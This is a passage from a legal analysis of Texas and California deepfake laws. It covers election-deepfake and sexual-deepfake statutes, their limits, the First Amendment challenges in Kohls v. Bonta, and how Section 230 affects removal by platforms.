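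In other respects subsection (d) is much narrower, since it applies only to fabricated events, requires an intent to deceive and covers only the 30 days before an election. The word "and" also limits it to people who both make and spread a video, which leaves out those who merely repost one. McClure conceded that answering a lie with the truth might not be an adequate alternative to subsection (b), and Texas could make that argument more strongly about a fake released days before a vote.

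Yeary (2024), the lone dissenter in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, argued that falsely attributing a message to someone else may be a kind of fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. This gives the state another defense, since a deepfake that shows a candidate saying something they never said arguably does the same. But a challenger might reply that Texas could require a label instead, as most states do, which would restrict less speech than a ban. Subsection (d) has a better chance of surviving a challenge than subsection (b) had, but the National Law Review was too confident.

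No court appears to have ruled on the question. Stafford could challenge subsection (b) because prosecutors had charged him under it, but nobody seems to have been charged under subsection (d).

The legislature has also not changed the election law's wording. In 2025 the House passed a bill to require disclosures in political ads that use AI, but it stalled in the Senate, The Texas Tribune reported. In the same session legislators extended the state's separate crime of sexual deepfakes, but not the election law, from videos to still images, according to the Reason Foundation's *Texas amends non-consensual sexual deepfake law to include images*. On 31 October 2026, three days before the midterm elections, KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) still described deepfake ads as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days of a campaign.

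## California: lawsuits by candidates and by victims of sexual deepfakes

California left enforcement of its deepfake laws to the people harmed, who can sue. Assemblymember Marc Berman, a Democrat from Palo Alto, introduced both of the state's 2019 bills, and both took effect on 1 January 2020. A candidate can sue someone who breaks AB 730, but that person does not face jail because the law created no crime. Route Fifty was therefore wrong to write that it would make California the third state to "criminalize deepfake videos". AB 730 covers only the distribution of political deepfakes, so a campaign worker who makes one and never releases it has not broken the law. CEB's *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season, California Legislates Deepfakes* (2019) made a smaller mistake in describing AB 730 as a ban on creating or distributing them.

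### AB 730: election deepfakes

AB 730 rewrote section 20010 of the state's Elections Code. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), the section prohibits anyone from distributing "materially deceptive" audio or visual media of a candidate within 60 days of an election, if they act with actual malice and intend to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter into voting for or against the candidate. The candidate must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. Someone who forwards a fake believing it is real is not liable.

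Media is materially deceptive if it would look or sound authentic to a reasonable person and would give that person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the unaltered original would (quoted in Metwally, *Manipulated Media*). Comparing media with an original suits edited footage better than many deepfakes. If someone uses AI to invent a speech that a candidate never gave, there is no original, and a defendant could argue that the definition does not apply.

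Distributors can avoid liability by adding a label stating that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated". According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the label must stay on screen throughout a video. In an audio recording, a voice must read it clearly at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that. The Republicans' fake video of James Talarico carried a faint label for most of its length, which would not have been enough.

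Satire and parody are exempt even without a label. Broadcasters may show a fake as part of a news program if they acknowledge doubts about its authenticity, and they are not liable for political ads they are paid to air. Newspapers and news sites may publish a fake if they state clearly that it does not accurately represent the candidate.

A candidate who appears in an unlawful fake can ask a court to stop its distribution and can sue for damages. The court may order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which should discourage candidates from bringing weak cases.

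### AB 602: sexual deepfakes

AB 602 protects anyone realistically depicted through digital technology as nude or performing a sexual act they did not perform. JD Supra's *If Signed by Governor, California Bill AB-602 Will Provide Private Right* explains that what a defendant must have known depends on their role. Someone who made the image and intentionally disclosed it is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the victim had not consented, while someone who only passed it on is liable if they actually knew.

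The student who posts a sexual deepfake of a classmate to amuse his friends would therefore be liable in California, although he has arguably committed no crime in Virginia. A friend who forwards it would be liable only if he knew the classmate had not agreed to it. Like Virginia's law, AB 602 does not cover someone who makes such an image and keeps it to himself.

Consent must be in writing, and labeling the image as fake is no defense. AB 730 rightly treats labels differently, because a voter who reads one knows that the candidate did not say those words, while a label does little to reduce the humiliation of a sexual deepfake.

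Under the 2019 text, victims could recover the defendant's profits and either their actual losses or a sum set by the court. That sum ranged from $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The choice matters because emotional harm is hard to value in money. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees.

California strengthened the law in October 2025, when Governor Newsom signed AB 621. The bill raised the two maximum sums to $50,000 and $250,000 and extended liability to people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the conduct. It also allowed public lawyers, such as the attorney general and city attorneys, to sue, so victims no longer depend entirely on their own money and persistence.

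### Ferraro on platforms, and the attacker nobody can find

In March 2020 Ferraro and colleagues described the two laws briefly and accurately. They wrote that AB 602 allowed victims of "some" sexual deepfakes to sue, and that AB 730 allowed candidates to sue anyone who distributed unlabeled election deepfakes with actual malice. This was more precise than Ferraro's accounts of the Virginia and Texas laws, which left out important limits.

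The paper's readers were companies, and the California laws are of little use to them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a doctored audio clip makes a chief executive seem to insult an ethnic group. Neither California law covers that, so the executive would have to rely on older claims such as defamation.

Ferraro and colleagues noted that platforms kept their immunity under Section 230. They did not discuss how this affects a victim whose attacker is anonymous or abroad, so what follows is an inference from the law, not Ferraro's view.

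Suppose an anonymous account posts a deepfake of a city council candidate three weeks before the vote. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the platform reveal who owns the account. California courts protect anonymous speech, so she must first show a plausible case. Even then, the platform may have only a throwaway email address and an IP address that leads to a server overseas. If she does learn who posted it, delivering court papers abroad can take months, and a foreign court may not enforce a California judgment.

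A candidate who wins her case under AB 730 may also be unable to make the platform remove the video before election day. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court ruled that the review site Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews, although a court had found them defamatory in a suit against their author.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act now helps victims of sexual deepfakes by requiring platforms to remove the images, but no equivalent federal law protects candidates.

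### Cheapfakes and the Pelosi video

Berman wrote AB 730 after an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, spread online in May 2019. The video was a cheapfake, real footage slowed down to make her seem drunk. When Malwarebytes asked Ferraro about laws against such videos, he said he thought it would be "very hard to write a bill" that covered them all, because a broad definition could also cover regular editing. His example was a broadcaster cutting away from a candidate's speech to show the audience, which can change viewers' impression of the speech without malice.

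AB 730's definition seems to cover the Pelosi video. Someone intentionally manipulated the footage, many viewers took it to be authentic, and it gave a fundamentally different impression of Pelosi by making her seem drunk. The definition does not mention AI, so it doesn't matter that the method was simple.

Even so, Pelosi could not have used AB 730 against the original post of the video that prompted the bill. The law applies only in the last 60 days before an election, and her next one, the March 2020 primary, was more than nine months away.

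Ferraro's example is harder to classify because a shot of three bored people in a cheering crowd could make a popular candidate look unpopular. A court would probably find that the shot does not fundamentally change the meaning of the speech, and a broadcaster making a routine cut would lack the required intent anyway.

Campaigns present more difficult cases. Suppose a candidate says, "I would close the hospital only if the state cut off its funding," and an opponent's ad stops after "hospital". The editor knows that the clip is misleading and wants the candidate to lose votes. AB 730 may well apply, although campaigns have long used selective quotation in their ads. Ferraro was right that the boundary is hard to draw. AB 730's test of the distributor's state of mind works fairly well for news organizations, but it protects campaigns less because they nearly always intend to influence votes.

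### The argument over AB 730 and free speech

The bill passed the Assembly 67–4 and the Senate 29–7. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California then asked Newsom to veto it, warning of voter confusion, malicious lawsuits and the suppression of speech. The state's news publishers objected that the bill threatened free speech without giving victims new rights, since candidates could already sue for defamation. They also thought its exceptions for labeled media were "almost certainly insufficient" to protect lawful speech, Route Fifty reported.

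Erwin Chemerinsky, the Berkeley law dean, replied that the government may often prohibit false speech, as it does with perjury and false advertising. He relied mainly on the actual malice rule from libel law, which AB 730 adopts.

That defense of the law is strong when a fake damages someone's reputation. A fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe is defamatory, and the First Amendment does not protect a person who knowingly spreads it. But AB 730 also covers fakes intended to deceive voters, whether or not they are defamatory. A fake clip of a candidate supporting a higher gas tax could make her lose the election without being defamatory, because supporting a tax is not disgraceful.

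Chemerinsky's argument and the publishers' therefore apply to different parts of AB 730. The part that overlaps with defamation is probably constitutional but adds little beyond a faster route to court. The rest gives candidates something new, but Chemerinsky's main argument does not support it.

### AB 2839 and the Harris parody

A dispute over a parody led California to go further. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "a deep state puppet". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk reposted the video, which drew more than 100 million views, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed for Kohls's side by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group. Newsom wrote that the video "should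 be illegal". AB 730 did not prohibit it, because the election was more than three months away and the law exempts parody.

On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which applied to large platforms. Kohls challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer, later joined the litigation.

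AB 2839 covered media that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, as well as fakes about election officials and voting machines. Anyone who received such media could sue. Satire was lawful only with a label. Judge John Mendez blocked enforcement on 2 October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

Mendez issued his final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), on 29 August 2025. He accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, citing the robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But he held that AB 2839 failed strict scrutiny because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, public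 education and defamation claims under existing law, would be inadequate.

He also found the law too vague, because nobody could say in advance whether a fake video would harm a candidate's prospects. A video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please her supporters and anger everyone else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video. Mendez also wrote that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke".

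The order bars the attorney general and the secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. It does not formally stop a private person from suing someone else under the law, although that defendant could cite Mendez's reasoning. California did not appeal, so other judges can follow the ruling but don't have to. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii blocked a similar law there.

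### Would AB 730 survive the same test?

The order does not mention AB 730, and several of its reasons would not apply to that older law. AB 730 exempts satire outright. It is also less vague, because it depends on what the distributor intended rather than on a guess about how voters will react. Only the candidate shown in the fake can sue under AB 730, whereas Mendez objected that AB 2839 let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar". He suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who had been harmed, which would bring AB 2839 closer to defamation law.

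Other reasons would also apply to AB 730. It singles out speech about candidates, so it too would face strict scrutiny, and it gives news organizations special treatment. It also requires distributors who want to avoid liability to add a prominent label, and Mendez was suspicious of compelled labels on much more than satire.

The most serious problem is that candidates have alternatives to either law. They can answer a fake publicly or sue for defamation. Requiring actual malice would not solve the problem, because Mendez read *Alvarez*, the Medal of Honor case, as protecting even deliberate lies unless they cause a legally recognized harm. AB 730 is easier to defend than AB 2839, but under his reasoning it would probably still fail, at least for fakes that are not defamatory.

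### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 was meant to fill the gap that Section 230 leaves for candidates. It required platforms with at least a million users in California to give residents a way to report election deepfakes, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label unlawful material within 72 hours. Candidates and officials could go to court if a platform did not comply.

Mendez struck this law down on different grounds, citing Section 230, which prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. He reasoned that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job and that adding a label resembles editing, so a law that penalizes a platform for leaving a post up or unlabeled treats the platform as a publisher. He also thought compliance would be nearly impossible because platforms would need to know what at least 866 candidates in the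 2026 elections had or had not said.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that the plaintiffs had also argued that the law would chill political speech, but Mendez did not rule on that argument. His injunction protects X and the video site Rumble. California separately agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other online service, but that agreement ends if the state wins its appeal.

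The state appealed in September 2025. It argues that AB 2655 does not make platforms monitor their users, because they have to act only when someone reports a post. It also argues that a platform with no discretion over a post is not making a publisher's choice. Alliance Defending Freedom answers that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice. The challengers have the stronger argument, because the immunity would mean little if a state could avoid it by making removal compulsory.

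The parties were still filing briefs in March 2026. That month Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, reported that eleven outside briefs supported the challengers. In July, MultiState still listed California among the states where courts had blocked laws.

This ruling does not threaten AB 730, which expressly preserves platforms' rights under Section 230. The first version of AB 2655 contained a similar clause, but legislators deleted it a month later. AB 2655's fate suggests that keeping such a clause is prudent. Ferraro does not appear to have commented publicly on either of Mendez's rulings.

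### The end of AB 730

No court appears to have ruled on AB 730, and Law360 had found no lawsuits under it by 2023. Tashman (2021) argued in *Malicious Deepfakes* that the law fails to address the problem it was written for.

AB 730 was originally due to expire on 1 January 2023, while AB 602 had no expiry date, according to DWT (2019), a law firm's account of the two statutes. Legislators later extended AB 730 to 1 January 2027. Unless they have extended it again, it will lapse less than two months after the 2026 midterms, and an older version of section 20010 will return. That version applies to campaign pictures in which someone has superimposed a candidate's image, and it does not cover video or sound.
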